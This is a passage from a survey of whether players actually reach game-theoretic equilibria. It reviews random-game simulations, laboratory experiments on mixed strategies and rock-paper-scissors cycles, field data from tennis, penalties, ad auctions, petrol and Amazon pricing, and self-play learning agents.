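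Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility proof for players who remember only the last round still holds, since it concerns rules that must succeed in every game. Johnston and colleagues show that the exceptions are rare among large games. However, they don't address how long convergence takes, and players may need an impractically long time to reach an equilibrium by chance. One player's mistake can also move the whole group to a different equilibrium, because every outcome that isn't a pure equilibrium can lead to every pure equilibrium.

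These results are consistent with the frequent failures that Pangallo and colleagues found. With two players and many actions, almost no game with a pure equilibrium has a best-reply path to one from every outcome. But players who switch at random to any better reply would usually have a path. Both many-player papers also give all arrangements of best replies equal weight, so they don't show what happens when the players' interests conflict. Pangallo and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding players to competitive games with infinitely many actions made convergence less likely. In the roughly 37% of large games where every equilibrium is mixed, players who follow best replies never settle.

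### Real games are not random draws

People don't play randomly generated games, which is the obvious objection to all these simulations. Pangallo and colleagues reply that random games are a null model, like May's ecosystems. Ecologists already knew that many real ecosystems are stable, but nobody knows in advance whether a market or an election campaign is stable. In an earlier version of the paper, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) list oligopoly pricing, financial trading, auctions and party competition as examples of complicated and competitive games. They argue that if such games turn out to have few cycles, someone should explain why.

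This is a good reason to study random games, but it doesn't show that equilibrium is a poor assumption in any particular market. In many real games, similar actions have similar payoffs, but the random draws leave this out. A shop usually earns about as much charging €10.01 as €10.00, while neighbouring actions in a random game have unrelated payoffs. Structure of this kind can remove cycles. In supermodular games, for example, actions have a natural order and a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others, as when one firm's price rise encourages its rivals to raise theirs. Best replies don't cycle in these games, even with many actions. Pangallo and colleagues suggest drawing random games that come increasingly close to this structure, as they did with potential games, to see how quickly the cycles disappear.

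## Laboratory experiments with people

Random games show how often simple learning rules fail, but people may not follow any of those rules. Outside a laboratory, researchers usually have to guess the payoffs. In a laboratory, they can choose the game, pay people according to its payoffs and compare the players' choices with an equilibrium calculated in advance.

### Averages near equilibrium, choices that depend on the past

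O'Neill (1987), in *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*, used a card game that people find easy to understand. Two players each pick an ace, a two, a three or a joker. Player A wins if both pick the joker or if they pick two different cards other than the joker. Otherwise player B wins.

Suppose B plays the joker with probability *j* and splits the rest equally among the other three cards. A's joker then wins with probability *j*, and each of A's ordinary cards wins with probability 2(1 − *j*)/3. These probabilities are equal when *j* = 0.4, and the same calculation from B's side gives 0.4. In the only equilibrium, both players use the joker 40% of the time and each ordinary card 20% of the time, and A wins 40% of the rounds. Because each round ends in either a win or a loss, this prediction doesn't depend on how players feel about risk.

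On average, O'Neill's players used the cards and won rounds in almost exactly these proportions, but individuals differed from one another too much for all of them to have been playing the equilibrium mix. Nash's population interpretation, which requires only the group's shares to match the equilibrium, doesn't apply here because the same two people played each other repeatedly, so an opponent could exploit a player who used the joker too often.

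Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reexamined the order of the choices in O'Neill's data. They found strong evidence that players' choices depended on earlier rounds, and several players responded to their opponent's past moves. Play didn't move closer to equilibrium with experience. They infer that the players didn't expect their opponents to follow the equilibrium, since there is no point in studying the past moves of someone who randomises independently every round.

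Psychologists have found that people who try to produce random sequences switch too often and avoid long runs. If someone switches between heads and tails 60% of the time in matching pennies, an opponent who always bets on a switch wins 60% of the rounds.

Okano (2008), in *Minimax Play by Teams*, repeated O'Neill's game in Tokyo with 18 pairs of individuals and 18 pairs of two-person teams, using colours instead of cards. Over 132 rounds, the frequency of every combination of actions was within about two percentage points of the equilibrium prediction in both groups. Each team's own frequencies were closer to equilibrium than those of individuals, and teams won equally often with each action, as equilibrium requires. Among individuals, player B often kept losing by playing the joker when player A did too. But past rounds still influenced the choices of both teams and individuals, so discussing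 each move with a partner didn't make people's play random.

### Responding to one's own payoffs

In the equilibrium of lopsided matching pennies, raising Row's prize changes only Column's mix. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, tested a prediction of this kind with 50 students who played each game only once. In the basic game, Row earns 80 cents at top-left and bottom-right and 40 cents otherwise, while Column earns 80 cents whenever Row earns 40 and the reverse. Goeree and Holt then changed only Row's payoff at top-left:

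| Row's payoff at top-left | Row plays top: equilibrium | Row plays top: observed | Column plays left: equilibrium | Column plays left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Column's choices moved roughly as the equilibrium predicts, but Row's moved from one extreme to the other instead of staying at one half. If researchers had run only the symmetric game, equilibrium would have seemed to predict behavior very well. Goeree and Holt suspect that in some games it succeeds only by coincidence, for instance when mistakes in either direction reduce a player's payoff equally.

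Row players had good reason to choose top in the 320-cent game. With 16% of Column players choosing left, top earned an average of about 85 cents and bottom about 74 cents. Choosing left was a mistake for Column, because against Row players who chose top 96% of the time, left earned about 42 cents and right about 78 cents. This small share of mistakes by Column was enough to make top clearly the better choice for Row.

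Risk aversion can't explain Row's choices by itself. Column can earn only 40 or 80 cents, so whatever Column thinks of risk, Column is indifferent only when both actions have the same chance of earning 80, which requires Row to play top half the time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, fit the results of many such games well by combining risk aversion with a model of noisy choice. People can't learn from a single round, but Goeree and Holt report that the effect persists when people play repeatedly, citing experiments by Jack Ochs with a similar game.

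### Three games with the same equilibrium

To test whether learning matters, a researcher needs games that have the same equilibrium but in which learning rules behave differently. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, built three. The students saw three actions labelled A, B and C. In the first two games, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, as in rock-paper-scissors. The table gives a player's own payoff in each:

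| Own action | Unstable: against A | Unstable: against B | Unstable: against C | Stable: against A | Stable: against B | Stable: against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 66 | 36 | 24 | 66 |
| B | 72 | 60 | 30 | 96 | 36 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 72 | 60 | 24 | 96 | 36 |

The third game is the unstable one with A and B swapped, so the best replies run in the opposite direction. In all three games, the only equilibrium is to play A a quarter of the time, B a quarter of the time and C half the time, which gives an average payoff of 48.

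The games differ in how a tie compares with a win or a loss. In the unstable game, a win pays only 6 to 12 more than a tie, while a loss pays 30 to 60 less. Ties are almost as good as wins, which draws the group towards a single action, where ties are common. In the stable game, these gaps are reversed, so a win pays much more than a tie and a loss only slightly less, and players do better to spread out across actions. If the group's mix of actions moves smoothly towards the current best reply, it spirals in to the equilibrium in the stable game and out to a fixed loop in the unstable one.

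Cason and colleagues ran 11 sessions with eight students each. The students played 25 periods of three minutes, and each student played against the group's average mix. Players chose a mix by clicking on a triangle on the screen that represented all possible mixes. Colours showed what each point would earn against the group's current mix, or against its mix in the previous round when play was in rounds, so nobody had to calculate a best reply.

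The timing varied across conditions. In the instant condition, a player's mix jumped to the point they clicked. In the slow condition, it moved there gradually, taking ten seconds to cross from one corner of the triangle to another. In the two discrete conditions, the period had 20 rounds of nine seconds, and everyone's choices took effect together. Players could choose any mix in one of these conditions and only pure actions in the other.

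### The time average of the Shapley polygon

The time average of play may be predictable even if play cycles forever. In Shapley's game, the average never settles under ordinary fictitious play, which gives every past round equal weight. Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins showed in 2009 that in a class of unstable games the time average converges if players give recent rounds more weight. The path then approaches a closed loop, called a Shapley polygon, and the average over one lap is the time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP.

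In the unstable game, the loop is a triangle. One corner is a mix of 69% A, 3% B and 28% C. B has just become the best reply there, so the group moves towards B until it reaches 16% A, 78% B and 6% C. C then becomes the best reply, and the group moves towards C until it reaches 2% A, 9% B and 89% C. Finally A becomes the best reply and the group returns to the first corner.

The time average depends on how long each side takes. Write *x* for the group's mix and *b*(*x*) for the best reply to it, and let the mix change at rate

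$$\dot x = b(x) - x.$$

On the side that leads towards B, the share of players not using B falls exponentially from 97.2% to 21.9%, which takes ln(97.2/21.9), or about 1.49 units of time. The sides towards C and A take about 2.17 and 1.17 units. Over a full lap, the mix ends where it began, so the average of $\dot x$ is zero and the average of *x* equals the average of *b*(*x*). The TASP is therefore the share of time in a lap for which each action is the best reply: 24% for A, 31% for B and 45% for C. Players who followed this loop would earn about 51.1 on average, compared with 48 in equilibrium.

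### What the groups did

Cason and colleagues counted laps by drawing a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and recording each time the group's mix crossed it. Their rotation index is the number of counterclockwise crossings minus clockwise ones, divided by the total number of crossings. It is 1 if every crossing is counterclockwise, −1 if every crossing is clockwise, and near zero if there is no consistent direction. Theory predicts counterclockwise turning in the stable and unstable games and clockwise turning in the swapped one.

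*A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (Wang, Zhu and Xu, 2013) corrects two small errors in how the original program counted crossings, and the table uses the corrected indices. The last column gives the average squared distance between the group's mix and the equilibrium. This average would be 0.187 on the Shapley triangle.

| Game and timing | Average share of A, B, C | Average payoff | Rotation index | Squared distance |
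|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, slow | 24%, 27%, 50% | 48.0 | 0.87 | 0.014 |
| Stable, instant | 23%, 27%, 50% | 47.6 | 0.65 | 0.039 |
| Stable, discrete mixed | 24%, 29%, 46% | 48.0 | 0.38 | 0.048 |
| Stable, discrete pure | 25%, 32%, 43% | 47.6 | 0.13 | 0.093 |
| Unstable, slow | 23%, 28%, 49% | 49.1 | 1.00 | 0.044 |
| Unstable, instant | 25%, 32%, 44% | 49.8 | 0.94 | 0.112 |
| Unstable, discrete mixed | 23%, 34%, 43% | 49.7 | 0.79 | 0.089 |
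| Unstable, discrete pure | 21%, 34%, 46% | 50.7 | 0.79 | 0.129 |
| Unstable with A and B swapped, slow | 30%, 24%, 46% | 48.8 | −0.93 | 0.048 |

In the slow condition of the unstable game, groups made about eight laps in three minutes and averaged fewer than one crossing in the wrong direction. When Cason and colleagues swapped two actions, the laps reversed direction. This reversal would be hard to explain without some form of best-reply learning, because both games have the same equilibrium.

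Groups also kept circling in the stable game, where smooth best-reply learning predicts that the cycles die out. The cycles were smaller than in the unstable game and usually shrank from the first period of a block to the last, but in continuous time the groups remained about 0.1 from equilibrium even in later periods. Cason and colleagues suggest that the groups overshot. In their simulations with noisy best replies at one noise level, the stable game settles only if the group moves less than about 30% of the way to its target in each step. This explanation fits the table fairly well, since the distances from equilibrium are smallest in the slow condition and largest when everyone chooses a pure action at once. But Cason and colleagues worked it out after collecting the data, so the experiment didn't test it independently.

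All the cycles were smaller than the Shapley triangle. Cason and colleagues attribute this to imprecise best replies. Under the replicator dynamic, a group in the unstable games would move outward to the edge of the triangle, but no group settled into cycles that large.

### How well the TASP predicted the averages

In the unstable games, Cason and colleagues could statistically reject the Nash equilibrium as a prediction of average play in all five conditions, but could reject the TASP in only two. Average payoffs were higher than in the stable game under every timing, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts no difference. The payoffs fell between the Nash and TASP predictions, and were closer to the TASP's in three of the five conditions, although Cason and colleagues count four.

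The two predictions differ by only about six percentage points for B and five for C, so either would have been good enough for estimating rough long-run frequencies. In the slow condition of the unstable game, which had the clearest cycles, the average mix was nearer to the Nash equilibrium than to the TASP.

In an earlier experiment, *Testing the TASP* (2009), Cason, Friedman and Hopkins used a game in which the predictions are far apart. They added a fourth action, "Dumb", to rock-paper-scissors. Dumb pays 90 against rock, paper or scissors and nothing against itself. It is never the best reply to a single action, but it does well against an even mix of the other three. In the unstable version, rock, paper and scissors each pay 120 for a win, 90 for a tie, nothing for a loss and 20 against Dumb. In the stable version, a win pays 150 and a tie 60. In each game's only equilibrium, players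 use Dumb half the time, but Dumb is not part of the unstable game's Shapley polygon. The average payoff on the polygon is 90, twice the equilibrium payoff of 45.

In the experiment, 144 students in groups of 12 played in random pairs for 80 rounds. Half the sessions paid 2.5 times as much per point as the others, because theory predicts that people who respond more precisely to payoffs will move further from an unstable equilibrium.

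| Game and pay | Dumb: Nash equilibrium | Dumb: TASP | Dumb: observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, high pay | 50% | 0% | 26% |
| Unstable, low pay | 50% | 0% | 37% |
| Stable, high pay | 50% | does not apply | 38% |
| Stable, low pay | 50% | does not apply | 42% |

Players used Dumb least in the unstable game with high pay, as the learning theory predicts. But they still used it 26% of the time, which is about as far from the TASP as from the Nash equilibrium, and close to the 25% expected if they chose among the four actions at random. Dumb became more common over time in every treatment, including the unstable ones, where learning was supposed to eliminate it. Cason and colleagues estimate that it would level off at about 22% in the unstable game with high pay. They conclude that the TASP predicted the direction of the differences but not their size.

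One reason may be that the students didn't learn in the way the theory assumes. In fictitious play, players consider what every action would have earned, but a statistical model fitted to the students' choices suggests that they responded almost entirely to the payoffs they received.

### Are there cycles when everyone moves at once?

The cycles are clear when players adjust continuously, but most experiments use separate rounds. Cason and colleagues reported no significant cycling in the two discrete conditions of the stable game. After correcting the counting errors, Wang and colleagues still found none around the Nash equilibrium. They then tried starting the line from other points in the triangle, using 23% A and 26% B for the mixed condition and 22% A and 40% B for the pure condition. With these lines, the rotation was statistically significant in both conditions, and they concluded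 that every treatment had cycles.

The evidence for this is mixed. Groups might well circle their own average instead of the Nash equilibrium, and Wang and colleagues say their starting points are close to the observed averages. But in the pure condition the average was 25% A and 32% B, some distance from 22% and 40%. Searching for a good place to draw the line also makes a significant result more likely by chance, and their tests don't correct for this. On the other hand, none of the six groups in either condition turned clockwise on balance. If the cycles are real, they are slow. Groups completed a net four laps in 100 rounds in the pure condition and six in the mixed condition, compared with about 98 in the same playing time under instant adjustment.

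A longer experiment gives better evidence for slow cycles in separate rounds. In *Do cycles dissipate when subjects must choose simultaneously?*, Xu and Wang (2012) had 72 students play ordinary rock-paper-scissors for 300 rounds. The students played in groups of six, with new random pairs each round, and saw only their own results. A win earned 2 points, a tie 1 and a loss 0. Xu and Wang drew their line from the equilibrium, so they didn't have to search for it.

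Average choices were close to one third each. Yet the groups crossed the line about 29 times in the predicted direction and 20 times in the other, for a net 8.5 laps, or one net lap every 35 rounds. Nine of the 12 groups had a net rotation in the predicted direction, one had a net rotation in the other direction, and two had none. The pattern became statistically significant only after more than 100 rounds, which may be why shorter experiments missed it, including one by Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy in which groups of eight played for 100 rounds.

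Zhijian Wang, Bin Xu and Hai-Jun Zhou published a larger study from the same laboratory in 2014, *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*. It had 360 students, again playing 300 rounds in groups of six, and the prize for winning varied between groups. Wang, Xu and Zhou also found slow, persistent cycles, which they traced to how players respond to the last result, particularly a tendency to repeat an action after winning with it and change after losing, known as "win-stay, lose-shift".

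This habit can make a whole group cycle from rock to paper to scissors even if nobody predicts what others will do. When rock is common, players who chose paper win more often and tend to repeat it, while players who chose scissors lose more often and tend to change. Paper becomes more common, which then favours scissors. The group moves in the same direction as it would under best-reply learning, so a cycle alone doesn't show which rule people are using.

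### Pay, time and experience

Laboratory games are short and the stakes are low. In the continuous-time experiment, students earned about $25 for a 100-minute session. Defenders of equilibrium can reasonably ask whether people would come closer to it with more money at stake. The experiment with Dumb gives some evidence that they would not, because higher pay moved play further from equilibrium in the unstable game. But that difference was only just statistically significant, and even the higher pay was modest, so the result is weak evidence about decisions worth thousands of dollars.

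Longer sessions might also bring play closer to equilibrium. Use of Dumb was still rising towards its equilibrium share when the sessions ended, and nobody knows whether it would have got there. But in the 300-round rock-paper-scissors experiments, the cycles persisted, and longer play made them easier to detect.

Most subjects are students who have never played the game before. In 2008 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional footballers played close to equilibrium in the laboratory and that their choices did not depend on past rounds. But Steven Levitt and co-authors, who tested professionals in 2007, found that they did no better than students. A person may randomise well in a familiar setting but not in an abstract game with cards or coloured buttons, which is one reason to study professionals at work.

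## Observations of markets and sport

Professional athletes should be among the people most likely to play a mixed equilibrium. They have practised the same few situations for years, the stakes are high, the games are close to zero-sum, and a good opponent will exploit any habit. But researchers who watch them can't set the payoffs and often can't see both players' choices.

### Tennis serves

Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, treat each first serve in tennis as a small game. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver leans one way or the other at the same moment. Each player's payoff is the probability of winning the point. In their made-up example, the server wins these shares of points:

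| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium, the server serves left 53% of the time, the receiver leans left two-thirds of the time, and the server wins 65% of points in either direction.

The theory makes two predictions that an observer can check without knowing the payoffs. The server should win equally often in both directions, since otherwise they would gain by using the better direction more. Serves should also be serially independent, so past serves don't help predict the next one.

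The prediction of equal win rates mostly tests the receiver, whose mix makes both serve directions equally good for the server. Equal win rates therefore don't show that servers use the equilibrium mix.

Walker and Wooders used videotapes of ten tennis matches between top male players, most of them finals of major tournaments. They treated each match as four separate games, one for each combination of server and side of the court, because players' strengths differ between the two sides. This gave 40 games with 3,026 first serves in total. The server's win rates on serves to the left and to the right differed significantly, at the 5% level, in only one of the 40 games, while chance alone would produce about two. Across all 40 games, equilibrium play would produce differences at least as large as those observed 85% of the time. They also applied the test to the 50 people in O'Neill's card experiment,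 and it rejected equal win rates for ten of them.

The players did less well at making each serve independent of earlier ones, because they changed direction too often. In one of the 40 games, Stefan Edberg's 69 serves formed 40 runs (unbroken sequences in one direction), when about 31 would be expected by chance. If serves were independent, a departure from randomness as large as the one across all 40 games would occur only about once in a thousand times. O'Neill's subjects also switched too often, and by more than the tennis players did.

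With about 75 serves per game, the test of win rates can easily miss a real difference. If the server wins 65% of points and uses both directions equally, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If the receivers in the example leaned left half the time instead of two-thirds, servers would win 68.5% of points on the left and 61% on the right. Walker and Wooders calculate that their test on all 40 games would have only a 58% chance of detecting this. The chance would rise to 98% if receivers leaned left 40% of the time. The ten matches are therefore good evidence against large mistakes by receivers but not against moderate ones.

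Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, later analysed a much larger data set of nearly half a million tennis serves from more than 3,000 matches, recorded by ball-tracking cameras. They showed that the earlier statistical tests are not valid for samples this large and developed a more powerful one. Men's win rates were very close to the theory's predictions, and women's were somewhat less close. Higher-ranked players' win rates were also closer to the predictions than those of lower-ranked players. This fits the idea that people learn to play mixed equilibria with enough practice, but players who are good at being unpredictable may also be more likely to reach higher rankings.

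The larger samples still show evidence of serial dependence. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon: Comment*, Hsu, Huang and Tang (2007) studied men's, women's and juniors' matches and found that the players passed both tests. But in their working paper, *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?*, they argue that serves may still depend on earlier serves, on how well those serves worked or on how long the match has lasted. In *Randomization and serial dependence in professional tennis matches*, Spiliopoulos (2018) used about a hundred times as much data as either of the first two studies and found that serves do depend on earlier ones.

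Switching serve direction too often might not be a mistake. The tests assume that payoffs stay the same throughout a match. If receivers return a serve better just after seeing a similar one, a server has a good reason to change direction, and some serial dependence would be part of the equilibrium.

### Penalty kicks

Football penalties are a simpler case because the ball travels so fast that the goalkeeper usually has to choose a side before seeing where it will go. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Tim Groseclose (2002) studied 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues and found results consistent with equilibrium. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, analysed more than 1,400 penalties and found that players succeeded equally often with each choice and that their choices did not depend on their earlier ones.

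Palacios-Huerta reports that his tests have substantial power, but few players take many penalties. If a kicker scores 80% of the time and has taken 30 penalties, half to each side, the difference between his scoring rates on the two sides has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Even a large weakness on one side could therefore go unnoticed.

Researchers can pool penalties against different goalkeepers to get a larger sample, but pooling can make a kicker's scoring rates on the left and right look unequal when they are equal against each goalkeeper, as the theory requires. Suppose a kicker takes 100 penalties against a weak goalkeeper and 100 against a strong one, and scores 90% of the time against the weak one and 60% against the strong one, whichever side they choose. The equilibrium mix can differ between opponents. If the kicker goes left 80 times against the weak goalkeeper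 and 20 times against the strong one, the pooled scoring rates are 84% on the left and 66% on the right. *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* shows that treating different opponents as identical leads to false rejections of the theory.

One solution is to have the same players face each other many times. In *Testing mixed strategies in the field* (Sentana, 2025), junior footballers did this by taking penalties on a real pitch, and the results were consistent with equilibrium. These players were not professionals, so equilibrium play may depend on familiarity with the situation rather than elite skill.

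Larger datasets from other sports seem to fit equilibrium less well. Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt (2009) examined more than three million baseball pitches and about 125,000 plays in American football. They concluded that pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched between options too often. Their measures of success are more debatable than a point in tennis, because a single pitch or play rarely decides anything. Professionals seem to come close to equilibrium in some simple, familiar games, although they do not fully randomise. It is still risky to assume that they come as close in more complicated games.

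### Bidding for search advertisements

Firms are also experienced and have money at stake, but market games are not zero-sum and often have no stable pair of bids or prices. In 2002 Overture, which Yahoo! later bought, auctioned places next to search results. The highest bidder for a keyword got the top place, and the next highest got the second. Each advertiser paid its own bid for each click on its advertisement and could change that bid at any time.

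With two advertisers, no pair of bids is stable. The advertiser in second place should bid only the minimum, because a higher bid costs more without improving its position. The advertiser in first place should then bid just a cent more, but that lets the other take first place very cheaply.

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, give an example in which a click is worth $0.60 to advertiser 1 and $0.80 to advertiser 2. The minimum bid is $0.05:

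| Advertiser 1's bid | Advertiser 2's bid | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | $0.61 | Advertiser 2 takes the top place |
| $0.05 | $0.61 | Advertiser 1 won't pay more than $0.60, so it takes second place as cheaply as possible |
| $0.05 | $0.06 | Advertiser 2 keeps the top place for 55 cents less |
| $0.07 | $0.06 | Advertiser 1 takes the top place |
| $0.07 | $0.08 | Advertiser 2 takes it back |
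| $0.59 | $0.60 | After 52 more raises, advertiser 1 reaches its limit and drops back to $0.05 |

On a graph, the top bid forms a sawtooth, rising gradually and then dropping suddenly. Some advertisers used software to set their bids. They entered the most they would pay for a click, and the software raised the bid in one-cent steps up to that limit and lowered it whenever the ad would still keep its position.

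Edelman and Ostrovsky examined every bid for 1,000 leading keywords between June 2002 and June 2003. They found the sawtooth for most keywords, most of the time. When more than two advertisers were bidding, the one that gave up the top place dropped its bid to a cent above the third-highest, not to the minimum.

During these cycles, the advertiser who valued the top place most held it only about half the time. Overture probably lost revenue, at least on popular keywords. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated its revenue from an auction in which each advertiser pays for the loss its presence causes the others, which makes it best to bid one's true value. Revenue from keywords with at least ten bidders would have been about 7% higher on average. For the average keyword in the whole sample, it would have been about a third lower. Both estimates are lower bounds on the revenue from such an auction,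 because the true values may have been higher than the observed bids.

By 2005 Google and Yahoo! had moved to rules based on second-price auctions, in which an advertiser pays roughly the next-highest bid. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top advertisement for ten keywords about every seven minutes for nearly two weeks. The median stay at the top was 14 minutes on both sites. They suspect that bidders were still cycling, but they could see only the rankings, not the bids. The median also exaggerates the instability, because it counts a brief stay as much as a long one. For "arthritis" on Google, one advertiser often stayed on top for hours, with interruptions of about seven minutes by another.

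### Petrol prices

Francis Edgeworth described a similar cycle in prices in the nineteenth century. Suppose two sellers have no costs, each can serve 60 customers, and 100 customers will each pay up to €1. Customers go to the cheaper seller first. If one seller charges €1, the other does best to charge 99 cents and sell 60 units. The sellers keep undercutting each other until one charges 67 cents. The other would earn 60 × €0.66 = €39.60 by undercutting again, but can earn €40 by charging €1 to the 40 customers left over. It therefore raises its price to €1, and the cycle starts again.

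This game has no pure equilibrium when both sellers set their prices at the same time. In its mixed equilibrium, each seller draws a price at random from between about 67 cents and €1, with an average of 81 cents. The cycle covers the same range and averages about 83.5 cents, so it would be hard to tell the two apart from average prices. An observer could tell them apart from the order of the prices, because the next price in the cycle is easy to predict.

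Researchers have found price cycles of this shape in many retail petrol markets. Michael Noel (2007) documented them in Toronto, where prices fell by about 13% over a cycle. The usual fall in petrol markets is about 10%. Drivers can see prices from the road and petrol differs little between stations, so a small price cut can attract many customers. Why a station would raise its price first is harder to explain, because its rivals can keep their lower prices for a while.

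### When the cycle itself is an equilibrium

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (1988) showed that farsighted firms can also produce these cycles. In their model, two firms sell the same product at the same constant cost and take turns setting prices. Both firms have unlimited capacity, so if they competed only once, they would charge about what the product costs them, and those prices would be a pure equilibrium.

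In one equilibrium of the repeated game, prices never settle but move in a cycle. The firms undercut each other until the price is so low that further small cuts aren't worthwhile, and then one of them cuts its price all the way to cost. Both would like the price to go back up, but the firm that raises it first loses its customers until the other follows. Each firm therefore randomises between waiting and raising its price, which is the only decision in the cycle that they randomise. Once one firm raises its price, the other sets a price just below it, and the undercutting starts again.

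The cycling bidders and petrol stations might therefore have learned an equilibrium of the repeated game, though not of a single round. Zhongmin Wang (2009) tested this idea with petrol prices in Perth, Australia, before and after a law made stations set prices simultaneously and only once a day. Wang concluded that the Maskin–Tirole equilibrium describes pricing well in both periods.

But this is weaker support for equilibrium than it seems. Maskin and Tirole's model also has equilibria in which prices stay constant, so it is consistent with both cycling and stable prices. Firms that look only one move ahead and undercut each other produce much the same pattern, as Edgeworth's example shows. The two explanations differ most clearly at the bottom of the cycle, where farsighted firms should wait for an unpredictable time before raising prices, while firms following a mechanical rule should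 raise them immediately.

### Repricing software on Amazon

Data from Amazon are detailed enough to show what happens at the bottom. Many merchants on the site sell the same product, and most purchases go through a single "buy" box that usually belongs to the cheapest offer. Merchants can hire a repricing company whose software responds within minutes to an alert that a rival has changed its price. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses data from one such company, including more than a billion alerts for about 860,000 products between August 2018 and March 2020.

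Merchants mostly choose between two types of pricing rule. An undercutting rule sets the price slightly below the cheapest rival's until it reaches a minimum, then keeps it there. A resetting rule also undercuts, but when the price reaches the minimum, the rule raises it to a high price and starts again. Some merchants reset at a fixed time instead. Cycles that last a day almost always restart at night, when few people are buying and a high price loses few sales.

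One example is a running shoe that Amazon and an outside merchant both sold. Their prices fell by about ten cents in total and then rose again, in cycles that took 1.67 hours on average. Amazon always raised its price first, without the hesitation that Maskin and Tirole's model predicts, and the other merchant soon followed. The two sellers split sales roughly equally. At the average price in the cycle, the outside merchant kept about 35% of the price as profit after costs and fees, although competition between sellers of identical shoes would normally push profits close to zero.

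Musolff estimates that when firms start using repricing software, they at first cut their own prices by 16.93% and market prices fall by 9.67%. When a firm later adopts a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rise by 11.4%. Price cycling was fairly rare, even among products where at least one merchant used repricing software.

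Musolff explains the cycles as an equilibrium between merchants who choose the settings of their software and leave the price changes to it. If one merchant uses an undercutting rule and the other a resetting rule, there are settings that neither gains by changing, and prices cycle under them. In one example, production is free and customers buy 20 − *p* units at price *p*, so a monopolist would charge 10. The merchant with the resetting rule does best to let the price fall to 4 and then raise it to 16. The average price is about 10, and together the merchants earn 88% of what a monopolist would, compared with 50% in a Maskin–Tirole cycle with the same demand.

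Two undercutting rules would drive the price down to cost, and so would two resetting rules, so the merchants need one of each to keep it higher. This makes the choice of rule a game with a mixed equilibrium. In Musolff's model, merchants who gradually switch to the more profitable rule end up divided between the two in about the equilibrium proportions, which matches Nash's interpretation of a mixed strategy as the proportions of a population playing each strategy. This is a long-run prediction, and the data don't show that the market has reached it.

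Pricing software can also raise prices without any obvious cycle. Stephanie Assad and co-authors (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose by 28% once both had adopted such software. Prices didn't change where a station had no local competitor, so the software probably raised margins by weakening competition. Learning algorithms have also produced high prices in simulations, but in real markets it is often unclear whether the software learned to charge more or a person set it up to do so.

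### Payoffs that researchers have to infer

Researchers can tell whether a cycle is an equilibrium or a failure to learn only if they know the players' payoffs, because they have to check whether anyone could have earned more by acting differently. Musolff had merchants' self-reported costs, but researchers usually have to infer payoffs from the behaviour they are trying to explain.

The search auctions show how much this can matter. Edelman and Ostrovsky took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as a lower bound on what a click was worth to it. They also assumed that the second place attracts 77.7% as many clicks as the first. With that figure, advertiser 1 in their example should not fight for the top place all the way up to $0.60. If a click is worth $0.60, the top place at a bid of *b* is better than the second place at $0.05 only if

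$$0.60 - b > 0.777\,(0.60 - 0.05),$$

which means that *b* must be below about 17 cents. An advertiser who keeps raising its bid after that is following its software's rule and not playing a best reply.

Alternatively, the advertiser might be bidding sensibly and value clicks much more highly. By the same calculation, someone who looks only one move ahead would give up at $0.60 if a click were worth about $2.52. The observed bids would be the same whether the advertiser values a click at $0.60 and bids badly or values it at more than four times as much and plays a best reply in every round. Assuming that bidders are in equilibrium would rule out bad bidding without testing for it, so some economists have tried to estimate bidders' values from the weaker assumption that they have low regret.

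## Experiments with agents trained by self-play and reinforcement learning

Unlike in most markets, researchers studying a computer game know the payoffs exactly and can run millions of rounds. They can also freeze a trained agent and train a second one to beat it, which is a much more direct test of how close the first is to equilibrium.

Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded actions more likely. An agent's strategy, or policy, is often a neural network that takes in what the agent can see and outputs a probability for each action.

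### Going in circles

In naive self-play, an agent trains only against its current self. If it favours rock in rock-paper-scissors, this training shifts it towards paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before, so the agent appears to improve steadily even though it is cycling. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that in larger games, agents can forget how to beat their own earlier versions.

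Some reinforcement learning methods can't play a mixed equilibrium because they always choose the action with the highest estimated value. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each action directly, so they can mix. But their basic form resembles gradient play, which spirals away from equilibrium in matching pennies.

Researchers can detect loops by playing saved versions of an agent against each other. Suppose version A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 55%. David Balduzzi and co-authors showed in the late 2010s how to split such results into a transitive part, which a single rating per version explains, and a cyclic part. Each version's rating is its average margin over 50%, counting its margin against itself as zero, so A gets 5, B gets 0 and C gets −5.

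| Match | Margin over 50% | Difference in ratings | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +20 | +5 | +15 |
| B against C | +20 | +5 | +15 |
| C against A | +5 | −10 | +15 |

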